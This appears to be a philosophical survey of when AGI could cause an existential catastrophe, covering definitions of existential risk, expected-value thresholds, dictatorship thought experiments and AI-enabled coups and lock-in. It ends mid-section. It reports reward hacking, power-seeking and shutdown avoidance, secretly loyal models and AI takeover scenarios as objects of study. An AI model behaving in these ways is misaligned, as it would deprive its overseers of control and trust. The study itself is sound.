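# When would artificial general intelligence cause an existential catastrophe? Definitions, conditions and arguments

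## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that building it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, already listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways intelligent life on Earth might end.

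*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini), a survey of the philosophical arguments, reports little consensus: a small, vocal group treats extinction as the default result of advanced AI, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preparing for, and some doubt that the risk warrants even preparation. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) notes that the stricter the definition of doom, the lower its probability.

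### AGI, superintelligence and the AI of late 2026

AGI has no agreed definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring this with the kinds of tests used to measure human cognition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has defined it as an AI that can do more or less every cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. It adds that Hassabis's definition leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion.

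The worry about catastrophe depends on what AI could do to the world, so the complaint about the word "general", though fair, does little to weaken it. Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better label for the dangerous property, meaning great skill at the various tasks that help in gaining power. A system could have that skill without consciousness and without any single quantity called intelligence.

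Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people expect it to follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does the work of improving AI. The threat may not require superintelligence, though. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. Software is easy to copy, so the number of systems might make up for their lack of superhuman ability.

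As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Methods for aligning and monitoring these models are still imperfect.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

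Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner can endure. A genocide is local and, for its victims, terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks occupy the worst corner of this grid, global and terminal, where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade falls outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover from it. (Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.)

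The better-known definition came later, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" brings in a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts. Extinction is a question of fact, but whether a rich and technologically advanced future falls far short of what was possible is partly a question of ethics.

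In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. For Ord, losing that potential means lock-in to a bad set of futures, where lock-in is a state of the world that has become very hard to ever change. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his qualification that the destruction may be only nearly complete, leaving a remote chance of recovery. Ord deliberately leaves vague how remote that chance must be. An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis warns against using the term for the catastrophe itself, as many writers do.

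All these definitions depend on permanence, and a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper, explains why. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of that time. Bostrom calculates the loss as 10¹⁶ lives, assuming that a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years and that each lives about a century.

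The comparison rests on an unstated assumption that the surviving 1% would rebuild. If they never could, a war that killed 99% of people would be much closer in badness to one that killed everyone. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the size of the loss also depends on contested questions in population ethics, such as whether the absence of future people is a loss at all.

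Permanence also matters because societies mostly learn through trial and error, and an existential catastrophe leaves no later chance to apply the lesson, as Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch.

A "permanent" outcome lasts for the rest of humanity's possible future. An "irreversible" outcome is one that nobody can feasibly undo, which is close to what Bostrom means by "irremediably". An outcome can be permanent without being irreversible, since people might live forever under a regime that they could have overthrown but never did.

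### Three end states

Extinction means the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an event that killed billions would not meet this standard. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the last survivors would die, as well as people in cities.

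In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation never returns. In the conversation with Fitch, Ord gives the example of a catastrophe that damages the environment so badly that humans remain foragers forever. Bostrom expects that survivors would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, such as one following a global nuclear war, so he asks anyone who proposes a permanent collapse to explain why civilisation would not recover.

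Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of real influence over its own future. It can happen even while people are numerous and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one gradual route, in which institutions hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until nobody has a realistic way to take them back. Ord's corresponding category, the unrecoverable dystopia, is wider in one respect because its rulers could be human, as in a global totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

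Scholars disagree about what counts as disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues include a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one in which AI systems hold political control and allow people considerable freedom in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition would include the second world, provided that humans had permanently lost influence over civilisation's direction. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of a forecast and still disagree about whether it describes an existential catastrophe.

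A global catastrophe is not existential if people recover from it, however terrible it is. The death toll is therefore a poor guide. An event could kill a huge number of people and leave survivors who rebuild, while a takeover (AI systems gaining control of the world against human wishes) might kill few people and still be permanent.

### The bare argument and its gaps

Stripped of detail, the case for existential catastrophe from AGI runs like this:

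1. AI becomes very capable.
2. Some system or group uses that capability against human interests.
3. The human response fails.
4. Nobody can undo the result.

Very capable AI would not necessarily cause an existential catastrophe. An AI that outdoes every living mathematician but only checks proofs on an isolated computer has almost no power. If it were connected to the world, its goals might still be harmless. If its goals were harmful, people might notice and switch it off. If they failed and a disaster followed, the survivors might rebuild. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that the AI would have power and harmful goals, that people would fail to stop it, and that the disaster would be permanent. Each of these is a plausibility condition, something that must be true for progress in capability to lead to an existential catastrophe on a given path.

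Definitions can easily close some of the gaps unnoticed. Cappelen and colleagues use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They list four "survival stories" in which a premise fails: scientific barriers stop progress, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. No story involves an extremely powerful AI that lacks the means to threaten humanity, because they define "extremely powerful" as having those means. No story involves a quick recovery either, because near-extinction, as they define it, lasts for thousands of years. These definitions are legitimate, but someone who accepts only that AI will become much smarter has not accepted the premise that it will become extremely powerful.

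**Power.** An intelligent system gains power through access to money, machines, weapons, or people who act on its advice. Bales and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A supercapable system might run sophisticated disinformation campaigns, design weapons or profit from the stock market. A large population of cooperating copies might gain collective power through their numbers. Or humans might hand over power because the systems are useful, even without any cunning on the AI's part, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

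**Goals.** Humans may be the ones who intend the harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself, or nobody. Since it's possible that nobody intends it, there is a reason to read "against human interests" in the bare argument as describing the effect, without implying hatred.

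*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says that most of the literature concentrates on misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This has already happened on a small scale. In one case described by Bales and colleagues, developers chose a poor reward for a system playing a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. In another experiment, a system that had learned to gather shields against monsters kept gathering them in a new setting with no monsters, where the behaviour was no longer useful.

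According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not guarantee that a system will outgrow such goals. Bostrom (2012) states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build.

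The second idea, instrumental convergence, is the claim that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, even agents with a goal that sounds harmless, such as counting sand. For example, an agent can do more for its goal if nobody switches it off, and an AI that tries to prove theorems could use money to hire assistants or pay for computers. Researchers call it power-seeking when an agent gains resources, influence or protection from shutdown as a means to some other goal. There are exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to do nothing, which has little use for money. Philosophers also dispute how far the claim holds for the systems people will build.

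**A failed response.** People can decline to build a dangerous system, test it, limit its access or shut it down. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues give several reasons why this might not be enough. Some developers may not take the danger seriously, and competition between companies or governments rewards speed over care. A system might also appear safe during development and become dangerous only in use, when it is too late for a warning to help.

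**Permanence.** Even a disaster on the scale of civilisation leaves open what happens next. Sienicki and Sienicki make the point with an accounting identity. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, Q for the probability that humanity avoids every existential end state given that catastrophe, and E for the event that at least one such end state occurs. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

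Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would avoid a permanent loss in nine such cases out of ten. The first term is then 1%, so treating the full 10% as existential risk would overstate this term tenfold. The second term covers existential outcomes that occur without the catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, so leaving it out would understate the total. The identity doesn't determine these probabilities, and evidence for a high P(C) is not evidence for a low Q. A long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible either, because that requires an explanation of what prevents it.

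Anyone who proposes a path from AGI to existential catastrophe therefore has to explain what the end state is, why nobody could undo it, and what must go wrong first.

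## A dictatorship with a small chance of escape: when is a catastrophe existential?

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test definitions of existential catastrophe with a thought experiment in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping it. The takeover would clearly be terrible, but it is less clear whether it belongs in the same category as human extinction, because the slight chance of escape makes it hard to say that anything is permanently lost. The puzzle is the same whether the rulers stay in power by using AGI or by relying on informers and secret police.

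### Why extinction is too narrow

The simplest definition counts only events that end the existence of humanity's descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord test it on a harsher regime, which uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and leaves no chance of escape. After the regime has lasted for thousands of years, a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everybody dies. Under the simplest definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But humanity had already lost its prospects when the regime took over, and after that something was bound to kill everyone eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want a definition that counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

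Greaves raises further problems for the simple definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so extinction can be a catastrophe only if it comes early. It also would not be a disaster if humans slowly evolved into another species, or if they left an uninhabitable Earth for good homes elsewhere. Greaves therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. This still leaves out the dictatorship, a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level forever, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but does not hasten extinction.

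### If people escape, was the loss permanent?

Bostrom's 2013 definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so when escape from a dictatorship is impossible, it correctly places the existential catastrophe at the takeover. A slight chance of escape makes the definition harder to apply. Calling the takeover non-existential because people may yet escape excludes an event that people should strive to avoid for the same reasons as extinction. But if someone calls it existential and people escape two centuries later, rebuild and flourish, the label was wrong because the loss was not permanent, even though the person who applied it had judged the odds correctly.

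A life sentence in prison is a parallel case. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists it among the "terminal" outcomes for an individual, alongside death and severe brain injury. Some prisoners with life sentences do get out, but it would be odd to wait to see whether a particular prisoner does before calling the sentence a disaster.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out a related problem with the word "permanent". If an event crippled civilisation for billions of years and civilisation then recovered, the damage would not have been permanent, so the event would not count as an existential catastrophe. Ord's allowance for a remote chance of recovery avoids some of this problem.

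Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that potential comes in degrees. The regime greatly reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability, and "value" means whatever people care about and want in the world.

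For example, suppose the future is worth 80 in expectation before the takeover. Life under the regime is worth 0, the same as immediate and painless extinction, and an escape would restore a future worth 80. If the chance of escape is 1%, the expected value after the takeover is 1% of 80, or 0.8, so the takeover has destroyed 99% of the future's expected value.

How large a fraction is "large"? Greaves calls the threshold α and measures the loss against extinction. An event is an existential catastrophe if

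value lost through the event > α × value lost through immediate, painless extinction.

Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks that 50% would also be reasonable. The choice makes no difference when the chance of escape is 1%, but it does when the chance is 30%:

| Chance of escape | Expected value left | Share lost | Existential at α = 50%? | Existential at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
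| 1% | 0.8 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 24 | 70% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 48 | 40% | No | No |

If the chance of escape is 30%, whether the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends entirely on where the threshold is set. Greaves accepts this because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague, so a definition with a vague threshold fits it.

The quality of life under the regime matters as much as the chance of escape. If the regime is tolerable and worth 20, even a 1% chance of escape gives an expected value of 20.6. The takeover has then destroyed about 74% of the original 80, which makes it an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. If life there is so bad that the regime is worth −40, a 30% chance of escape gives an expected value of −4. That is a loss of 105%, which is worse than extinction and makes the takeover an existential catastrophe at either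 threshold.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that, surprisingly, their definition allows humanity to suffer more than one existential catastrophe. Suppose the regime takes over, leaving a 1% chance of escape, and that chance later disappears. Both events are existential catastrophes, because each destroys most of the expected value that existed just before it. In the example, the takeover destroys 79.2 units and the loss of that chance destroys 0.8. The first loss is 99 times the size of the second, so it would be a mistake to compare existential catastrophes by counting them. People already living under the regime, though, would have only the remaining 0.8 units left to protect.

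If people do escape, expected value jumps from 0.8 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". The takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape, because the escape is a separate event that made up for it. The origin of life may have been an earlier eucatastrophe, since it could have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future.

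Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among the possible future examples of a eucatastrophe, but her analysis implies that the gain from a good outcome need not equal the loss from a bad one. Suppose the future is worth 100 if AI turns out well and 0 if it turns out badly. If people start out 80% confident that it will turn out well, the expected value is already 80. A good outcome then adds only 20, which is probably too little to be a eucatastrophe, while a bad outcome removes all 80. If they start out 20% confident, a good outcome multiplies the expected value by five, from 20 to 100.

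### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

One could define an existential catastrophe without using probabilities, as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable. Under it, the takeover with a 1% chance of escape has a 99% chance of being existential, and nobody can be sure whether it is until the regime falls or history ends. People would still have strong reason to prevent it, since a high chance of an existential catastrophe is a high existential risk.

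But harmless acts can have terrible consequences. Suppose someone helps a stranger cross the road. The small delay changes when the stranger has children, and therefore which children they have, and a century later a descendant founds a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger brought about the loss, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", because nobody could have foreseen the result and it would give nobody a reason not to help strangers.

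The definition can't require that the harm be part of the event itself, because most of the value an existential catastrophe destroys lies in the long future afterwards. That requirement does work for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, whose victims died in the event that the name refers to. The definition could instead require that the harm be reasonably predictable, but that is already close to defining catastrophe by expected loss. Greaves prefers to use expected value explicitly.

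Writers differ on which kind of probability to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Bostrom's 2002 paper uses subjective ones, and gives the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people at the time worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk for people who didn't know that. Greaves chooses evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time.

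### The secret lock-in

To test whether an event would make expected value plunge, and so count as existential, the definition has to suppose that the event happens and work out the expected value under that supposition. It can't rely on how people's probabilities change when the event happens, because extinction, the most obvious case, leaves nobody whose probabilities could change. There are two standard ways of working out expected value under a supposition, and Greaves uses another dictatorship example to choose between them.

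In this case, which she calls Secret lock-in, life under the regime is grim, but a resistance movement has formed and people reasonably hope to win. In fact, powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. If everybody then finds out, is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

Suppose that before the discovery, on people's evidence, there was a 10% chance that the regime was permanent and a 90% chance that they would overthrow it and regain a future worth 80. The expected value was therefore 72.

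*Conditioning* on an event means discarding every possibility in which it does not happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. When people find compelling evidence of a lock-in, there nearly always is one, so the expected value conditional on finding such evidence is close to 0. The discovery therefore appears to have destroyed almost all value, and it counts as an existential catastrophe.

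*Imaging* means going through the possibilities one at a time, leaving the past as it was in each, and asking what would follow if the event happened. In 90% of them the regime is weak. It would still be weak if people came across evidence of a lock-in, and the evidence would simply be misleading. The expected value stays at 72, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. (If the news made the resistance give up, imaging would include that loss, because the discovery would have caused it.)

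Conditioning and imaging also give different answers about a barometer. Someone who learns that the needle has fallen should condition on that and expect a storm. When they use imaging to work out what would happen if they pushed the needle down by hand, they should expect the weather to stay the same.

Greaves takes the distinction from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a choice is evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Under imaging, the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. She prefers imaging because this answer seems right to her.

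The choice between conditioning and imaging may matter very little for decisions about prevention. Greaves concedes that conditioning wouldn't misdirect anyone's efforts, since people probably can't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. The choice matters more for dating a catastrophe. If the takeover happens in 2060 and the discovery in 2110, someone who forecast an existential catastrophe before 2100 was right under imaging, though in 2100 only the dictators' inner circle could have known it.

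We could instead read the probability of recovery as an objective chance, the kind used in ordinary descriptions of the world. In this sense a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even if physics fixes the result in advance. President Kennedy had something similar in mind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In Secret lock-in, the objective chance of recovery collapses at the takeover, whatever anyone believes, and the later discovery does not lower it further. Greaves hesitates over this reading because chances differ with the level of description, such as biology, psychology or social science, and it isn't clear which level to use.

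Evidential probabilities have their own problem with old catastrophes. If everyone has known about a lock-in for years, their evidence already includes it, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities. The natural fix is to use the evidence from just before the event.

### What "potential" could mean

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, and Greaves considers three readings of the word.

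Potential could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape has not reduced humanity's potential, since people might still reach a future as good as the best one possible before. Even extinction may not reduce it, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. Ruling out such a fluctuation as unrealistic would reintroduce probabilities, because "realistic" here can only mean "likely enough".

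Potential could instead be expected value. The dictatorship then destroys 99% of it, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended.

Or potential could be the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could. Suppose the regime would have a 60% chance of falling if its subjects followed the best available plan, but fear and mistrust will keep them from doing so, and the real chance is 1%. Much potential survives under this reading, so the takeover might not count as existential. Greaves rejects the reading for that reason. Many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow the best plan.

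She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just another word for expected value, and that saying "expected value" would be less confusing.

### Permanent, irreversible and merely enormous

If the frightened subjects never use their chance, their regime is permanent without being irreversible. A regime can also be irreversible, because nobody could ever remove it, and still end when an earthquake destroys its control centres.

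A 1% chance that a revolt ends the dictatorship adds as much expected value as a 1% chance that an earthquake does. The difference matters to someone deciding what to do, because people can organise a revolt. To argue that an outcome is an existential catastrophe, it is enough to show that recovery is very unlikely, for whatever reason. Showing that nobody could possibly reverse the outcome would also be enough, but it isn't necessary.

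*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about how to improve the long-term future, uses a similar standard for lock-in, which requires civilisation to enter a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. This standard is very demanding over a long enough future. In a reply to *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, one reader pointed out that rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, so even an AI dictator with fixed values might eventually give people a chance to escape.

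A small chance of escape each century adds up over a long future. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, or ten million centuries, the chance in each century must average about one in a billion for the total chance to be only 1%. A regime with a one in 100,000 chance of falling each century would almost certainly fall, on average after ten million years, and people would then have about 99% of the time left. This assumes that the chance stays constant and that people survive that long. Rulers might remove their weaknesses over time, and a supervolcano might kill everyone first. Still, a regime can be very hard to overthrow without being permanent, and someone who claims that a regime would be permanent has to explain what would keep its chance of falling so low for so long.

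A case from Greaves might make one want to restore the word "permanent", which expected value has so far seemed to make unnecessary. In "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a powerful sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, more than the total number expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of value is as great as in extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe by the expected-value definition, although humanity's later future is unaffected.

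Greaves doesn't insist that this result is wrong, but she says that none of the cases people actually worry about are like this one. They all involve damage that lasts across the whole future. A permanence condition would focus the definition on those cases, but would also make it somewhat less simple and less broad. Her preferred definition includes this condition, so the loss of expected value has to be permanent as well as large.

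Adding the word doesn't have to bring back the original puzzle. Greaves suggests one way of understanding it, which is to ask, for every later date, whether the event has destroyed a large fraction of the expected value from that date onwards. The dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape passes this test because, judged at the time of the takeover, expected value is much lower from every later date onwards. The sadist's crime fails because it doesn't reduce the value of the years after 2200. But a regime that was certain to collapse after 900 million of humanity's billion years would also fail, which is Torres's complaint again. Anyone who wants to count that regime as an existential catastrophe has to relax the condition or drop it.

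A loss can also be permanent but small. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity. If the future is worth 80 with neither an attack nor a world government, its expected value is 79.2 if people accept the risk and 76 if they accept the government. The government is the worse choice, but someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would still choose it, because a 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe at any plausible α.

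The paper concludes that altruists should look beyond existential risk, to any event where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Another reader of the forum summary was less sure that events short of existential catastrophe matter so much. This reader suggested that most things that could lock in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it might have been, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. If that is true, the choice between 50% and 90% seldom matters, but nobody has good evidence either way.

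### Whose values count?

The example used 80 for the future and 0 for the regime, but these numbers would be very different under other moral views. Under some views, Greaves's formula stops working.

According to person-affecting views in population ethics, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so on some of these views painless extinction is not an enormous loss. Views that give priority to preventing suffering can have a similar result. But the formula sets the threshold for an existential catastrophe at a fraction, α, of the value that extinction would destroy. If extinction would destroy only 1 unit of value instead of 80, then at α = 90% any event that destroys more than 0.9 units is an existential catastrophe, and a fairly ordinary disaster might qualify. Some people even think extinction would be good, because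 of what humans do to other animals. For them the right-hand side of the formula is negative, so an event that changes nothing would count as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves recognizes this problem and says that people with these views need a different benchmark, but she doesn't specify one. She also expects many of them to agree that a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover is an existential catastrophe, since its victims exist and suffer. The dictatorship may therefore be a less controversial example than extinction.

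**AI successors.** Greaves says that if AI systems replace humanity and flourish, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided they have the intelligence and sentience that make humans morally special. Even replacement by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe if the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives. *Are existential risks just about humanity* reports that Ord's focus on humanity is likewise not meant to exclude the value of other animals or of humanity's successors.

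Torres tests this attitude with a thought experiment. Researchers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, and it makes copies of itself that become superintelligent. The copies destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and flourish. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and arguably fulfilled its potential, so this isn't an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Torres thinks this is clearly wrong and proposes defining the victims as the current population or any future population "that we care about". Under that definition, the destruction of humanity by the copies would be an existential catastrophe, but the gradual evolution of humans into a wiser species would not.

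This shows how much depends on values. To someone who cares only about humans, the replacement destroys all 80 units. To someone who cares equally about any sentient being, it might destroy none, though the killing would still be a monstrous crime. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the machines are sentient, and that a future of unfeeling machines would be worthless, the expected value is 24, the same as with a 30% chance of escape from the dictatorship. Finneron-Burns argues more generally in *‘Humanity’* that whether extinction is worth preventing often depends on what "humanity" means, which in turn depends on what people value about humans.

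In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the usual definitions have an ideology built into them, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the view that there is value in moving beyond the present human form; total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that the far future is overwhelmingly important. Cremer and Kemp think this combination is rare. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

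Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. Many people would be delighted with that future, but Bostrom's more detailed classification counts failure to reach technological maturity as a kind of existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Expected value calculations can produce the same result. Cremer and Kemp cite estimates of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth and 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if humanity spreads through space. Someone who simply adds up lives, and gives the larger number a one in a trillion chance, gets an expected 10⁴⁶ lives. An event that confined people to Earth forever would eliminate almost all of them, even if everyone on Earth had a wonderful life. Someone who doesn't value simulated lives, or doesn't think that more lives make a better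 future, wouldn't consider that event a catastrophe.

One reply is that Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave "value" open, so anyone can fill in their own. Cremer and Kemp accept this in theory but say that techno-utopian values return in practice. Ord's book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They ask why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should agree. (Torres makes a similar point about anarcho-primitivists, who might say that humanity would reach its full potential by going back to hunting and gathering.)

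I think the reply succeeds only as a defence of the definition. A primitivist can use Cotton-Barratt and Ord's formula and get a different list of catastrophes, and has no reason to accept somebody else's list.

Ord has another answer, which is to protect humanity's options first and decide later what its potential is, during a long period of collective thought that he calls the Long Reflection. This has some force, since an asteroid strike would rule out almost every future that anyone wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to their potential without some idea of what it is. Efforts to reduce risk also involve trade-offs between values, as when a government proposes extreme surveillance to stop terrorists. And since the options worth protecting don't include dystopia, someone has to decide what counts as one.

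People agree more about extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves suspect that most people would want to avoid it, though not necessarily for the sake of future billions. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports five studies, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, which found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society. This suggests that concern about extinction is widely shared, but it is little evidence of how people view technological stagnation or a future without simulated minds.

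Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions are too ambiguous for rigorous risk assessment, because they don't say how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. The 30% case shows this problem. A researcher can fix it by stating a threshold and a probability of recovery, which is easier than stating the values. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what makes a society good. A researcher could then estimate the chance that AI kills everyone without first answering moral questions. The researcher could also estimate how long a dictatorship would last, but would need a view about what makes a society worth living in before calling the dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

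## A human regime that AGI makes permanent

Totalitarian regimes have so far been short-lived. In a 2005 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell in war after less than thirteen years, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao Zedong's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or the world has just been lucky. If it was luck, future rulers might learn how to stay in power indefinitely.

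Regimes mostly end because of human actions, such as coups, foreign invasions, and heirs abandoning the founder's policies. An AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly could remove many of these threats to their rule, so this path to catastrophe doesn't require misaligned AI. Everyone outside a small ruling group would end up permanently disempowered, which is an existential catastrophe if life under the regime is bad enough and escape unlikely enough. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because the usual ways of correcting an abuse of power might still work.

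### How a small group could take power

Would-be dictators have always needed many soldiers to follow their orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this protection disappears once AI can do their work.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) describes three dangerous situations. A head of state might command AI systems that are openly loyal to him, such as military robots that obey even illegal orders. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to be secretly loyal to himself, and the government and army might then adopt it without knowing. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Any of these could lead to a military coup, a private build-up of weapons, or an elected leader dismantling the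 checks on his office. The paper's proposed safeguards include training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous blogger nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate rests largely on gut feeling. Nonplus thinks most of the risk involves a head of government, and that the two likeliest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because their own government can notice a company becoming too powerful and stop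 it.

Less advanced AI already helps governments repress people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of regime and finds features that enable authoritarian practices in all of them, including mass data integration and gaps in oversight. These features don't require advanced or even very accurate AI. AGI might therefore matter more for making a tyranny last than for starting one.

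### Keeping power after the founders die

The main argument that AGI could make a regime last comes from *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which claims that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim leaves open whether anyone would do this. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the argument with a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution forever.

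The regime first has to preserve its goals. A written constitution preserves only words, and later judges decide what the words mean. An AGI that understands the constitution can also preserve the founders' interpretation, because the regime can store exact copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

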